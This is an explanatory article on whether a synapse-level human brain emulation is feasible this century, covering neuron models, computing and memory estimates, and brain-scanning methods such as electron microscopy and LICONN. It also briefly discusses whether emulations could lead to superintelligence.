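# Whole-brain emulation at the level of the synapse: whether it can be done this century and whether it would lead to superintelligence

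## What a synapse-level brain emulation is

Whole-brain emulation is a proposed technique for copying a brain into software. Researchers would scan a brain finely enough to find its neurons and the connections between them, turn the scan into a model, and run the model on a computer, where it should behave as the original brain did. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) is a technical roadmap for the idea, written after a workshop in Oxford. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) surveys the field using the roadmap's vocabulary.

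Nobody has done this with a human brain. People disagree about whether anyone could before 2100 and about how much detail the copy would need. They also disagree about whether such copies, or AI built on what researchers learn while making them, would set off a rapid rise in machine intelligence. A model could do everything the brain did without settling whether it was conscious or was the same person as the brain's owner. The roadmap and the 2025 survey each set those two questions aside.

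### Neurons and synapses

A neuron receives signals through branching extensions called dendrites, which lead to the cell body, and sends its own signal out along a fibre called the axon. At rest, the voltage inside the cell is about 65 millivolts lower than outside. One incoming signal typically shifts that voltage by about 1 millivolt, and the shift soon fades. If enough shifts add up to raise the voltage 20 to 30 millivolts above rest, the neuron fires. Its voltage jumps by about 100 millivolts for one or two milliseconds, and this pulse, called an action potential or spike, travels down the axon. The textbook *Neuronal Dynamics*, by Gerstner, Kistler and colleagues, estimates that 20 to 50 input spikes must arrive within a short window to make a neuron fire. A given neuron's spikes all look alike, so the information is in their number and timing, not their shape.

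Most neurons in vertebrate brains pass signals through chemical synapses. At these synapses, the end of an axon branch comes very close to the next neuron without touching it. A spike arriving at the end of the branch triggers the release of a neurotransmitter into the gap. The neurotransmitter binds to receptors on the receiving neuron, which open channels in its membrane. Ions flow through these channels and change the neuron's voltage. An excitatory synapse pushes the voltage towards the firing threshold, and an inhibitory one pushes it away. Some chemical signals, called neuromodulators, instead change how neurons respond to their other inputs, often slowly and over a distance.

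Estimates of the number of connections per neuron vary. Gerstner and colleagues write that a single neuron in vertebrate cortex often connects to more than 10,000 others. Zanichelli and colleagues give 8,000 to 30,000 synapses per mammalian neuron, but point out that two neurons may share dozens of them, so 10,000 synapses might connect a neuron to only a few thousand others.

At electrical synapses, or gap junctions, proteins join the membranes of two cells and current passes directly between them. An open textbook chapter, *Synapse Structure*, describes them as faster than chemical synapses and, unlike those, able to carry signals both ways. They are a minority, but Purves, Augustine and Fitzpatrick (2001) note in *Electrical Synapses* that every nervous system has them, including the human brain. They matter for emulation partly because electron microscopy, which is used to make most wiring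 maps, tends to miss them.

Such a map is a connectome, a record of the neurons in a nervous system and the synapses between them. To make one, researchers chemically fix a dead brain, cut it into sections tens of nanometres thick and image each section with an electron microscope. Software traces every neuron from one section to the next, and people correct its mistakes. The finished map shows which neurons connect, through how many synapses, and the shapes of the neurons and synapses. Zanichelli and colleagues explain that electron microscopy captures little about which transmitter a neuron releases, which receptors sit at a synapse or where the ion channels lie. These determine how strong a synapse is and how readily a neuron fires. A connectome also contains no activity, since the tissue is dead. Modellers have to get the missing values from recordings of living brains or from a structure-to-function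 mapping, a rule for deriving how a neuron or synapse behaves from its shape, wiring and molecules.

### The point neuron

The leaky integrate-and-fire neuron is one of the simplest models that produce spikes. It is a point neuron, meaning that it has no spatial extent: all inputs add up in one place. *Integrate-And-Fire Models*, a section of the same textbook by Gerstner and colleagues, derives it by treating the cell membrane as a capacitor, which stores charge, alongside a resistor, through which the charge slowly leaks away. The voltage then follows

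τ · du/dt = −(u − u₀) + R · I(t)

where

- u is the voltage across the membrane at time t, and du/dt is the rate at which it changes;
- u₀ is the resting voltage;
- I(t) is the current flowing in, from synapses or from an experimenter's electrode;
- R is the resistance of the membrane to leakage;
- τ is the time constant, equal to R times the membrane's capacitance, and about 10 milliseconds in a typical neuron.

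The model's last rule is that the neuron fires when u reaches a threshold θ, and u drops at once to a lower reset value uᵣ.

The first term on the right pulls the voltage back towards rest and the second drives it up. Suppose a neuron has a time constant of 10 milliseconds, a threshold 20 millivolts above rest and a reset to the resting value, and receives a steady current for which R · I is 30 millivolts. Its voltage climbs towards 30 millivolts above rest, crosses the threshold after about 11 milliseconds, resets and starts again, which gives roughly 90 spikes a second. If the current is reduced until R · I falls below 20 millivolts, the voltage cannot reach the threshold and the neuron never fires.

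In a network, I(t) is the sum of the inputs arriving through the neuron's synapses. The simplest models give each synapse a fixed positive or negative weight, and each incoming spike adds a pulse of that size. More realistic models let the response rise and decay, or let a synapse weaken or strengthen for a few seconds under heavy use. Others add plasticity, the lasting changes in synaptic strength that learning depends on. One common rule strengthens a synapse when the sending neuron fires tens of milliseconds before the receiving one, and weakens it when the order is reversed.

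A compartment model divides the neuron into connected segments, each with its own voltage and ion channels, and lets current flow between neighbouring segments. It can therefore reproduce events confined to one part of the cell, such as a local spike in a dendrite, which a point neuron cannot represent.

### Simulation and emulation

Zanichelli and colleagues call a model of a brain a simulation if it produces the same outputs as the brain from the same inputs and starting conditions, even if it works differently inside. An emulation produces those outputs by reproducing the brain's internal causal dynamics at a stated level of detail.

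In their example, a large language model trained on one person's diary learns the writer's style and opinions and can imitate both convincingly. If asked about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, it will most likely invent a plausible one. An emulation of the writer's brain would retrieve the memory, or report that there was none. The diary holds far too little information to determine the state of the writer's brain, and more training on the same diary would not supply what is missing.

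Sandberg and Bostrom give a stricter version in a footnote. Suppose a system in state x receives an input s, moves to a new state f(s, x), and produces an output g(x). A second system, with rules F and G, simulates the first if it starts from nearly the same state, receives the same inputs and gives nearly the same outputs. It emulates the first if, in addition, F is the same rule as f, apart from a one-to-one relabelling of the states. Taken literally, this definition would rule out emulating a brain. Even three neurons can behave chaotically, so tiny differences at the start grow until the copy and the original diverge. The roadmap therefore suggests a looser standard, which requires only that the model's errors be smaller than the brain's own noise. The emulation would then do something the original might have done, though not necessarily what it did.

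To build an emulation that meets this definition, the builders need a list of the brain's parts, the connections between them, and the local rules by which each part responds to its neighbours. They also need enough theory to tell which data are relevant and to recognise when the model has gone wrong. They do not need to know why a patch of cortex is organised as it is, or how intelligence arises from it.

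### Levels of detail

Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish eleven levels of detail, adapting a scheme that the neuroscientist John Fiala proposed at the workshop. Each level from 4 to 10 includes everything in the previous level and adds to it.

| Level | Name | What the model represents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Computational module | Information processing in high-level terms, as in classic AI |
| 2 | Brain region connectivity | Whole regions as working units, and the links between them |
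| 3 | Analog network population | Neurons or groups of neurons, by their average activity over time |
| 4 | Spiking neural network | The firing of neurons, and synapses whose state changes |
| 5 | Electrophysiology | Ion channels, currents and voltages within each neuron |
| 6 | Metabolome | Concentrations of metabolites and neurotransmitters |
| 7 | Proteome | Concentrations of proteins and the activity of genes |
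| 8 | States of protein complexes | The way proteins fit together |
| 9 | Distribution of complexes | The place of those complexes inside the cell |
| 10 | Single molecules | The position and random behaviour of each molecule |
| 11 | Quantum | Quantum interactions within and between molecules |

A synapse-level emulation represents every neuron and every chemical synapse individually, but not the molecules inside them. It is at level 4 if it uses point neurons and level 5 if it uses compartment models. Ion channels are molecules too, but level 5 represents them as properties of a stretch of membrane rather than individually. Level 3 is too coarse because averaging loses the spikes, and models from level 6 onwards include the cell's chemistry. Models further down the table require more computing power but less understanding of how the brain works, because the physics of a molecule is better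 known than the function of a brain region.

Stopping at the synapse makes sense only if what happens at smaller scales can be summarised without loss, a condition Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation. A laser meets this condition because a few large-scale quantities predict its behaviour without tracking each atom, but a turbulent fluid does not. If the brain meets it at the synapse, an emulation could replace the underlying chemistry with a simple rule for how each synapse passes on signals and changes strength. Whether the brain does is an empirical question. In an informal poll at the 2007 workshop, most answers fell between levels 4 and 6, two participants hoped that something coarser would be enough, and two thought that elements of levels 8 or 9 might be necessary, at least at first. These opinions are weak evidence about brains, but they are why the roadmap concentrates on levels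 4 to 6.

### The minimum for an emulation

Zanichelli and colleagues try to fix a lower bound, which they call a minimal brain emulation. On the website that accompanies the report, *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, they give the criteria as follows:

- the model covers approximately all the neurons;
- an accurate connectome at the level of synapses constrains it;
- it includes different types of cell;
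- its neurons are at least point neurons;
- it runs at the timescale on which neurons fire.

A model that meets these conditions is only a candidate emulation. How faithfully it predicts the real brain has to be measured separately. The conditions also leave out plasticity and neuromodulators, so a model that never learned anything could meet them. Schons, who co-wrote the report, sets a stricter standard in *Building Brains on a Computer*, an essay for general readers. He argues that any viable emulation must include changes in wiring due to activity, along with some non-neuronal cells and modulatory systems such as hormones.

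Even "whole brain" has no agreed meaning. The report sets the threshold at 90% of the neurons in the biological brain, while the website sets it at 95% of the neurons across 95% of the brain's volume. The difference is about 15 neurons for the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has about 300, and more than 4 billion for a human brain, which has about 86 billion.

### A generic brain or a particular one

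An emulation could work as a human brain without reproducing any particular person's. Sandberg and Bostrom call a model a species-generic emulation if it shows the full range of typical human behaviour and the full capacity to learn. An individual emulation must also resemble one particular brain more closely than any other and keep most of that brain's memories and skills. For animals, they suggest testing whether someone who knew the animal can recognise it in the emulation.

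Emulating a generic brain and emulating a particular person's brain require different data. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a memo on the forum LessWrong, splits the task of emulation into "functionalization" and scanning. Functionalization roughly means working out how the parts behave, and researchers could do much of that on other brains, including animal ones. Scanning records the state of one brain. The split resembles the difference between knowing an artificial neural network's design and having its trained weights. For a generic emulation, approximate wiring might be enough, provided the result can learn. An individual emulation needs that person's particular connections and their strengths, because neuroscientists think most memories are stored there. The economic difference could also be large, since a copy of a trained engineer would already have her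 skills, while a generic brain would presumably need an education first.

### From brains to superintelligence

Superintelligence is machine intelligence far beyond that of the most capable humans in nearly every field. One way to reach it is an intelligence explosion, a rapid rise in machine intelligence in which improved systems make further improvements. A "neuromorphic singularity" is an intelligence explosion started by systems derived from brains.

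The most direct route to superintelligence is through emulations themselves. An emulation of one capable person would have no more than human intelligence, but because it would be software, its owners could copy it, run it faster than a living brain if the hardware allowed, and set the copies to work on better emulations or better AI.

Another route is neuromorphic AI, which uses principles taken from brains without emulating any particular brain. Sandberg and Bostrom expected partial results from emulation research to be useful in pattern recognition and AI, and counted this as a benefit. An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, treats the same prospect as the main danger. It argues that anyone working towards an emulation must gain a partial understanding of the brain first, and that unless this understanding is too weak for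 the work to have got far, developers of ordinary AI would probably use it long before an emulation ran. This assumes that partial knowledge of the brain would help AI developers, which is plausible but not guaranteed, because a wiring map that someone can run without understanding it might teach them very little.

The boundary of neuromorphic AI is blurry too. Today's artificial neural networks descend in part from the simplified neuron that Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described in 1943, yet few people would call a language model brain-derived. Schons compares such models to aeroplanes, which fly without a bird's feathers or muscles.

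Neuromorphic chips have circuits that imitate spiking neurons and synapses. They might run an emulation on less energy than conventional processors would need, or they might run neuromorphic AI that is not based on a brain scan. Neither strictly requires such chips, since a conventional computer can solve the same equations. A chip with as many artificial neurons as a human brain would still need the brain's wiring to emulate it.

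## Calculations of the data and computing power required

The size of a synapse-level emulation depends mainly on the number of synapses, and nobody knows that number well. One 2026 estimate for the human brain is 170 trillion. The simulated brain in *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) has 100 trillion. With 86 billion neurons, 170 trillion synapses is an average of about 2,000 per neuron, well below the 8,000 to 30,000 that Zanichelli and colleagues give for a mammalian neuron. Both figures can be roughly right, because most human neurons are small cells in the cerebellum with only a few inputs each. The cortex has about 16 billion neurons, and 8,000 to 30,000 synapses on each would make 130 to 480 trillion. *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs* (2025) gives a lower range of 1,000 to 10,000 synapses per cortical neuron. The calculations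 below use 170 trillion, and most of the totals would double if the true number were twice that.

### Storing the wiring and the images

To record a synapse, a file has to identify the receiving neuron and give the connection's strength. Numbering 86 billion neurons takes 37 bits, and another 8 bits allow 256 grades of strength. If the file groups synapses by sending neuron, it doesn't have to repeat the sender's number each time. The wiring then takes

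170 trillion × 45 bits ≈ 7.7 × 10¹⁵ bits ≈ 1 petabyte (10¹⁵ bytes).

Recording the position, shape and a few molecular measurements of each synapse would multiply the storage required several times, but petabyte storage is common even in small and mid-sized data centres.

The images from which software extracts the wiring are far larger. At a resolution of 10 nanometres, a cubic centimetre of tissue contains 10¹⁸ voxels (three-dimensional pixels), so a brain of 1,200 cubic centimetres contains 1.2 × 10²¹. At 2 bytes per voxel, that is 2.4 zettabytes (a zettabyte is 10²¹ bytes), or roughly 2.5 million times the size of the wiring file. Imaging human brains of 1,000 to 1,400 cubic centimetres would produce 2 to 2.8 zettabytes each, and imaging a mouse brain of 500 cubic millimetres would produce 1 exabyte (10¹⁸ bytes).

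Schons quotes a lower figure for the mouse, 500 petabytes, from a 2023 report by the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity. Storing 1 byte per voxel instead of 2 would account for the difference. Resolution matters more than bytes per voxel, because at 20 nanometres the human total falls by a factor of eight, to 0.3 zettabytes. At the original resolution, if researchers stained the tissue for many different molecules and recorded 30 colours, they would collect about 72 zettabytes, over four times the 16 zettabytes that Zanichelli and colleagues cite as the world's digital storage capacity in 2025.

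Existing methods can compress the images 128-fold without harming the later tracing of neurons, according to Zanichelli and colleagues. That would reduce the greyscale human scan to about 19 exabytes and the 30-colour scan to about 0.6 zettabytes. At a cloud price of $20 per terabyte a month, storing the greyscale scan for a year would cost about $4.6 billion. Moving the data looks manageable too. A greyscale scan lasting one year would produce about 600 terabits a second before compression and 5 after it, while detectors at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, produce about 8,000 terabits a second before filtering. Deleting images once the neurons had been traced would save more space, but Zanichelli and colleagues advise against this for the first brains because nobody yet knows which details in the images an emulation will need.

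### Operations per second

Computing speed is usually measured in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s), where one operation is an addition or multiplication of two numbers. A petaFLOP/s is 10¹⁵ operations a second and an exaFLOP/s is 10¹⁸. Simulators typically advance a brain model in steps of 0.1 milliseconds, so running it in real time, at the speed of a living brain, takes 10,000 steps a second.

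Simulating a leaky integrate-and-fire point neuron takes between 4 and 40 operations per millisecond, so 86 billion of them require 3.4 × 10¹⁴ to 3.4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. If each synapse has a fixed weight, the computer only has to add that weight to the receiving neuron's input when a spike arrives. If neurons fire once a second on average, which is at the low end for cortex, 170 trillion spikes arrive at synapses each second. At about two operations each, these require another 3.4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, bringing the total to 1 to 4 petaFLOP/s.

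The more detailed model that Zanichelli and colleagues use as a reference divides each neuron into five compartments. Every compartment follows the Hodgkin-Huxley equations, which track how sodium and potassium channels open and close as the voltage changes. The synapses follow the Tsodyks-Markram model of short-term weakening and strengthening, in which each one has a stock of resources that spikes deplete and rest restores. The report's data repository puts the cost at 345 operations per neuron and 8 per synapse at every step:

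- neurons: 86 billion × 345 × 10,000 ≈ 3.0 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s;
- synapses: 170 trillion × 8 × 10,000 ≈ 1.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s.

The sum is about 14 exaFLOP/s, and synapses account for 98% of it.

Nearly all of that work is unnecessary. A synapse that receives one spike a second is updated 10,000 times per spike, and almost all of those updates only track a smooth exponential decay. Because the decay is exponential, a program can skip updating the synapse until the next spike and then calculate its present state directly, a method called event-driven simulation. This takes about 100 operations per spike, most of them for computing three exponentials, so the synapses need only 170 trillion × 100 = 1.7 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. The neurons still need updating at every step, because their voltages never follow such a simple curve.

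| Model of a human brain in real time | Neurons (FLOP/s) | Synapses (FLOP/s) | Total (FLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point neurons, fixed synapses, event-driven | 3 × 10¹⁴ to 3 × 10¹⁵ | 3 × 10¹⁴ | 1 to 4 × 10¹⁵ |
| Five compartments, every synapse updated at every step | 3 × 10¹⁷ | 1.4 × 10¹⁹ | 1.4 × 10¹⁹ |
| Five compartments, synapses event-driven | 3 × 10¹⁷ | 1.7 × 10¹⁶ | 3.1 × 10¹⁷ |

With five-compartment neurons firing once a second, event-driven synapses would reduce the computing power needed to emulate a human brain 44-fold, calculated from Zanichelli and colleagues' own figures for each neuron and synapse. The reduction could never exceed 47-fold, because the neurons would still need the same amount of computation. Zanichelli and colleagues write that the reduction is several orders of magnitude, which is too high for a human brain.

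The method also affects how much computing power each detail requires. Modeling each neuron with 50 compartments instead of five increases the computing power needed for the whole emulation by only about 20% if the program updates every synapse at every step, but the event-driven version needs nearly ten times as much.

### Published figures that disagree

Schons gives two sets of figures that don't agree. In the main text of his essay, he estimates that a simple neuron needs 1 million to 10 million operations a second. That comes to 0.07 to 0.7 petaFLOP/s for a mouse, which has about 70 million neurons, and 0.09 to 0.9 exaFLOP/s for a human. A footnote gives 5 to 10 petaFLOP/s for the mouse and about 10 exaFLOP/s for the human, roughly ten times the top of each earlier range.

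The footnote's figures probably include synapses that the main text's figures leave out. Based on the per-unit computing requirements above, a program that updates every synapse at every step, with 2,000 synapses per neuron, needs 11 petaFLOP/s for a mouse and 14 exaFLOP/s for a human, close to the footnote's figures. Simulating only the neurons, with five compartments each, takes 0.24 petaFLOP/s for a mouse and 0.3 exaFLOP/s for a human, which are within the main text's ranges.

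The 2008 roadmap has a much wider range because it covers more levels of detail. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for level 3, where the model represents only average activity, 10¹⁸ for spiking networks at level 4 and 10²² for electrophysiology at level 5. They estimated 10³⁰ for level 9, which tracks where protein complexes are inside the cell. Their storage estimates ranged from 5 × 10¹⁵ bits, about 0.6 petabytes, to about 10²⁸ bits.

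The roadmap's level 4 figure is several hundred times the event-driven total for point neurons, but an inefficient program could need even more. If each synapse had a gradual response that took four operations to update at every step, simulating the point neurons would take 7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. The level 5 estimates are harder to reconcile. The roadmap's figure is about 700 times the step-by-step total for five-compartment neurons and 30,000 times the event-driven one. At the 2025 estimate of FLOP/s per compartment, 10²² FLOP/s would be enough to simulate about 170,000 compartments in every neuron, whereas Zanichelli and colleagues refer to hundreds in highly detailed models. The two estimates are therefore for very different models, even though both models represent ion channels.

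### The memory limit

A running emulation has to hold the current state of every synapse in fast memory. In the Tsodyks-Markram model, three changing quantities and the address of the receiving neuron take 4 bytes each, or 16 bytes per synapse. For 170 trillion synapses, that is 2.7 petabytes. The neurons add only a few terabytes even with five compartments each, so using point neurons saves hardly any memory. Fixed synapses, which need just an address and a weight, would still take 1.4 petabytes.

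The memory must be fast as well as large. Nvidia's H100, a chip introduced in 2022 that AI companies bought in large numbers, can do about 67 trillion ordinary operations a second but can read only about 3 trillion bytes a second from its memory. To use the chip's full computing speed, a program must do about 22 operations on every byte it reads. Updating a synapse takes 8 operations on 16 bytes, or half an operation per byte, so the chip would spend about 98% of its time waiting for data. At 10,000 steps a second, emulating a human brain would require reading 2.7 × 10¹⁹ bytes a second. That would take about 9 million H100s, although 210,000 could do the arithmetic.

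Event-driven simulation removes most of these reads, but those that remain are scattered across memory, which makes each one slow. Spikes must also travel between chips. Feng and colleagues ran their model, with point neurons and fixed synapses, on 18,432 nodes (units with their own processors and memory) of LineShine, a supercomputer in Shenzhen. The nodes have a combined peak of 2.2 exaFLOP/s, but the simulation sustained 0.024 exaFLOP/s, about 1% of that. Messages carrying spikes averaged 357 bytes, whereas network links approach full speed only with packets of 4,000 to 8,000 bytes. They do not report how fast the simulated brain ran compared with a living one, so the computing power needed for a real-time simulation can't be inferred from the 0.024 exaFLOP/s.

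The whole-brain model also needed the memory of at least 4,608 nodes, which have 2.7 petabytes between them. To save space, Feng and colleagues developed a way to avoid storing synapses. Brain imaging gave them the probability of connections between regions, and the computer drew the individual synapses at random. Since a random-number generator always produces the same sequence from the same seed, the program could recreate a neuron's synapses each time it fired. In a test on 144 nodes, this method and a more compact index reduced memory use to 22% of the original. An emulation of a scanned brain could not use this method, because no seed would regenerate the wiring that a particular brain acquired by growing and learning. The method would also fail for synapses that change as the brain learns.

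Processing speed has grown faster than memory bandwidth and capacity for decades. Zanichelli and colleagues report that every two years, peak processing speed has tripled, while memory bandwidth has grown 1.6-fold and the bandwidth of links between chips 1.4-fold. Over 20 years, those rates multiply processing speed by about 59,000, memory bandwidth by 110 and link bandwidth by 29. In 2004, Japan's Earth Simulator had 41 teraFLOP/s (a teraFLOP/s is 10¹² operations a second) and 10 terabytes of memory. El Capitan, an American supercomputer, has 1.74 exaFLOP/s and 5.4 petabytes, which is 42,000 times the speed but 540 times the memory. El Capitan could hold the state of the five-compartment brain, and its peak speed is more than five times what the event-driven version needs, but these figures don't show whether it could move the data fast enough to run in real time.

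### Chips for one emulation

The 2026 memo that divides emulation into functionalization and scanning estimates that a real-time human emulation would need 10,000 to 40,000 H100 GPUs, with a central estimate of 20,000. A language model wrote most of the appendices that contain the calculation, so the calculation needs checking.

The calculation doubles the same 16 bytes per synapse to make room for long-term plasticity, giving 5.4 petabytes. Storing numbers in 16 bits instead of 32 reduces this to about 3.5 petabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the emulation needs about 44,000 of them, which the memo rounds to 40,000. Deleting the weakest synapses until 2 petabytes or 1 petabyte remains gives the lower estimates of 25,000 and 12,500 chips, which the memo rounds to 20,000 and 10,000.

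The division is correct, but two of the three cases rely on deleting synapses, and nobody has shown that a detailed brain model still works afterwards. Storing the plasticity data as 16-bit numbers is also optimistic, because slow learning depends on tiny changes that may be rounded away. If those data stay at 32 bits, the total is 4.4 petabytes, or about 55,000 chips. The original 16 bytes per synapse also leave no room for a separate baseline strength and transmission delay.

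The memo estimates that the arithmetic requires 5,000 chips, but the figure should be about 9,000. Step-by-step simulation with plasticity requires 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, and the memo assumes that event-driven simulation cuts this 25-fold. Using 16-bit numbers then doubles each chip's speed to about 130 teraFLOP/s, but the memo counts this doubling twice. The conclusion still holds, because memory requires more chips than arithmetic in every case.

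A more serious problem is bandwidth, which the memo treats as no longer a limit once the simulation is event-driven. At one spike a second and 64 bytes of traffic per spike, 170 trillion synapses would generate 1.1 × 10¹⁶ bytes of traffic a second, enough to occupy 3,600 H100s reading at full speed. But the memo itself assumes that scattered reads achieve only 10 to 30% of full speed, which raises the number to between 12,000 and 36,000. If neurons fire three times a second, it is 36,000 to 109,000. Bandwidth is therefore about as tight a limit as capacity, and possibly tighter.

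A fairer range for this model, without deleting synapses, is about 40,000 to 100,000 H100s. Schons gives 20,000 chips for a human simulation, but that is enough only for the memory required. His 10 exaFLOP/s would require 500 teraFLOP/s from each of the 20,000 chips. An H100 can reach such speeds only in circuits built for multiplying large, dense matrices, and synapse updates are too irregular to make good use of them.

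### Matching the brain's abilities

*How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith 2020), a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, estimates how much computing power a machine would need to perform tasks as well as a human brain, whether or not it worked like one inside. Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would be enough.

One of his four methods did start from the brain's mechanisms, but it included only as much detail as task performance seemed to need. It gave 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s for signalling between neurons and for learning, and he argued that the brain's other signalling processes would not add much. The event-driven counts above produce numbers of this size. If 170 trillion synapses each receive one spike a second, and each spike takes 1 to 100 operations, the total is 1.7 × 10¹⁴ to 1.7 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s.

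Carlsmith's estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is about 300 times lower than the event-driven total for five-compartment neurons and 14,000 times lower than the step-by-step total. The estimates don't conflict, because a program that performs a task well can skip much of what neurons do, while an emulation has to reproduce it. A computer with 10¹⁵ FLOP/s wouldn't match a person through speed alone, because someone would still have to write or train the right program.

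In a 2015 blog post, the machine-learning researcher Tim Dettmers estimated that the brain performs roughly 10²¹ FLOP/s, a million times Carlsmith's estimate. His figure is higher largely because he counted computation inside dendrites. He argued from it that a singularity was unlikely this century.

Computing power has grown enough to weaken Dettmers's conclusion, even if his estimate for the brain was correct. In 2023 Google trained language models on a cluster with a peak of over 10 exaFLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic. The company xAI then assembled 100,000 H100s in its Colossus cluster, for a theoretical peak of about 100 exaFLOP/s (10²⁰ FLOP/s), a tenth of Dettmers's figure. A single H100 has a peak close to Carlsmith's figure. A brain model might use only 1% of peak speed, as on LineShine, in which case Dettmers's figure would require about 1,000 clusters like Colossus. If peak speed kept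 tripling every two years, closing that thousandfold gap would take about 13 years. Memory and links between chips have improved much more slowly, so the wait would probably be longer, but only a very long stall in hardware progress would rule out 10²¹ FLOP/s before 2100.

### The assumed level of detail

Each of these totals multiplies a number of parts by the computing resources needed per part, which depend on the biological features the modeller includes. Zanichelli and colleagues leave long-term plasticity, neuromodulators and non-neuronal cells out of both their reference models, and they warn that neither is an upper bound. Their estimates also cover only running a finished emulation. Fitting it to recordings from living brains could also take a great deal of computing, but they found no reliable way to estimate how much.

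Omitting molecular detail that turns out to matter could make an estimate of the memory required far too low. Suppose that each synapse's behaviour depended on 1,000 molecular quantities that no simple rule could summarise. Storing them at 4 bytes each for a whole human brain would take 680 petabytes of fast memory, 126 times as much as the El Capitan supercomputer has. If a simple rule does summarise them, 16 or 32 bytes per synapse may be enough. Only experiments on living neurons can settle which case describes the brain.

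## Measurements of brain scanning and tracing

Researchers have mapped the wiring of entire worm and fruit fly brains. In mammals, the largest samples they had traced by late 2025 were about a cubic millimetre, and people had fully checked fewer than 2% of the neurons in them. A human brain is about 1.2 million times the size of these samples. Mapping one depends mainly on how fast microscopes can image tissue and how much of the tracing can be automated.

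### From tissue to wiring map

Technicians usually start by pumping a fixative, a chemical that preserves the tissue's structure, through the animal's blood vessels as it dies. They then remove the brain and stain it. For electron microscopy the stain is osmium or another heavy metal, which makes cell membranes stand out.

The thinnest axons are about 50 nanometres wide and the gap at a synapse is 20 to 30 nanometres across, so researchers usually want images with voxels of 10 to 20 nanometres. At 20 nanometres, tracing an axon for one millimetre means following it through 50,000 images.

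Software aligns neighbouring images before it starts tracing. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the best recent methods misalign as few as 0.06% of image pairs. At that rate, a millimetre of axon would still pass through about 30 misaligned pairs. Many of these would be harmless, but misalignment is one of the main causes of tracing errors.

A neural network traces the neurons by predicting which voxels belong to the same cell. One common type, the flood-filling network, starts from a point inside a neuron and works outwards, adding voxels that seem to belong to it. Other networks find the synapses. Tracing software makes two kinds of error. A split error breaks one neuron into pieces, so the map loses connections. A merge error joins parts of different neurons, which adds false connections to the map. Proofreaders look for both and correct them by hand. Modern segmentation is exceptionally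 accurate, according to *NEURD offers automated proofreading and feature extraction for connectomics* (2025), but large maps still need this correction.

### Electron microscopy

Electrons don't travel far through tissue, so an electron microscope can only image a thin layer at a time. In transmission microscopy, the beam passes through pre-cut sections 30 to 100 nanometres thick. In scanning microscopy, the machine can image the surface of a block, then remove a thin layer and image the new surface. An ion beam can remove 5 to 20 nanometres at a time, so the resolution is about as good in depth as across the image. A diamond knife removes 25 to 100 nanometres at a time and covers large areas faster, but loses detail in depth.

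The fastest scanning microscopes split their beam into 91 beams that work in parallel. They can record up to 3.6 billion voxels a second in bursts. Over a year, with time lost to maintenance and changing samples, they average 100 to 200 million voxels a second, or 3 to 6 cubic millimetres a year with 10-nanometre voxels. An advanced microscope costs between $0.5 million and $10 million, and maintaining it for three to five years costs about the same amount.

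### Expansion microscopy and LICONN

An ordinary light microscope can't distinguish two points closer than about 250 nanometres across the image or 550 nanometres in depth. Expansion microscopy avoids this limit by enlarging the tissue. Researchers form a gel throughout a thin slice of brain, loosen the tissue chemically and add water. The gel swells and carries the tissue's molecules apart, ideally by the same factor in every direction. Repeating the process with a second gel enlarges the slice further. Routine methods expand tissue 4 to 16 times. At 16 times, 250 nanometres under the microscope corresponds to about 16 nanometres in the original brain.

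LICONN, a 2025 method, repeatedly expands tissue and stains nearly all its proteins. The resulting images are detailed enough for tracing software developed for electron microscopy. In mouse cortex and hippocampus, the method's resolution was about 20 nanometres across and 50 in depth. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the tracing was about as accurate as with electron microscopy.

LICONN took 6.5 hours to image 0.001 cubic millimetres, or about 17 million voxels a second. This rate is a twelfth of the best average for electron microscopes, but LICONN's voxels are larger, so by volume it is only about five times slower, at 1.3 cubic millimetres a year. It used a standard light microscope, which costs far less than a multi-beam electron microscope. Faster optics could therefore speed it up considerably without changing how researchers prepare the tissue.

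LICONN can also image chosen proteins in the same tissue as the wiring, using fluorescent antibodies that attach to them. In the first experiments, the researchers used these labels to distinguish excitatory from inhibitory synapses. They then trained a neural network to predict where some of the proteins were from the structural image alone, which could reduce the number of labels needed for a large brain.

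LICONN has been used to label connexin-43, a gap-junction protein that mainly joins astrocytes, which are non-neuronal cells. Most electrical synapses between mammalian neurons use connexin-36, so mapping them would take a different antibody. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore overstate the result for neurons when they say it shows that LICONN can map electrical coupling.

### X-ray microscopy

X-rays penetrate much deeper than electrons, so an X-ray microscope can image thick pieces of tissue that haven't been finely sliced. The brightest X-ray beams come from synchrotrons, large ring-shaped particle accelerators that many other scientists want to use.

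SYNAPSE, a collaboration of about ten synchrotrons, mostly in Asia and the Pacific, has imaged tissue at 1 cubic millimetre a minute. At that speed, a human brain would take 2.3 years. The collaboration hopes to reach 12 cubic millimetres a minute, which would reduce the time to about ten weeks. But it aims for a resolution of 300 nanometres, which is enough to show where cells are and where large bundles of axons run, but too coarse to show synapses. A cube 300 nanometres wide holds 27,000 voxels that are each 10 nanometres wide.

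One sharper X-ray method is ptychography, in which the beam illuminates overlapping spots and a computer reconstructs the image from the way the X-rays scatter. In 2023, researchers used it to image individual synapses at a resolution better than 40 nanometres, but it is still far too slow for a whole brain. Finer detail also requires a higher dose of radiation, which damages the sample.

### Protein barcodes

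E11 Bio, a non-profit research organisation, is trying to make neurons easier to tell apart. Payne, Sheridan and colleagues (2025), in *E11 Bio Releases PRISM Technology for Self-Correcting Neuron Tracing*, describe a pilot study in the mouse hippocampus. They injected a mixture of viruses, each carrying the gene for one of 18 protein tags. A random subset of the viruses infected each neuron, so each neuron filled with its own combination of tags.

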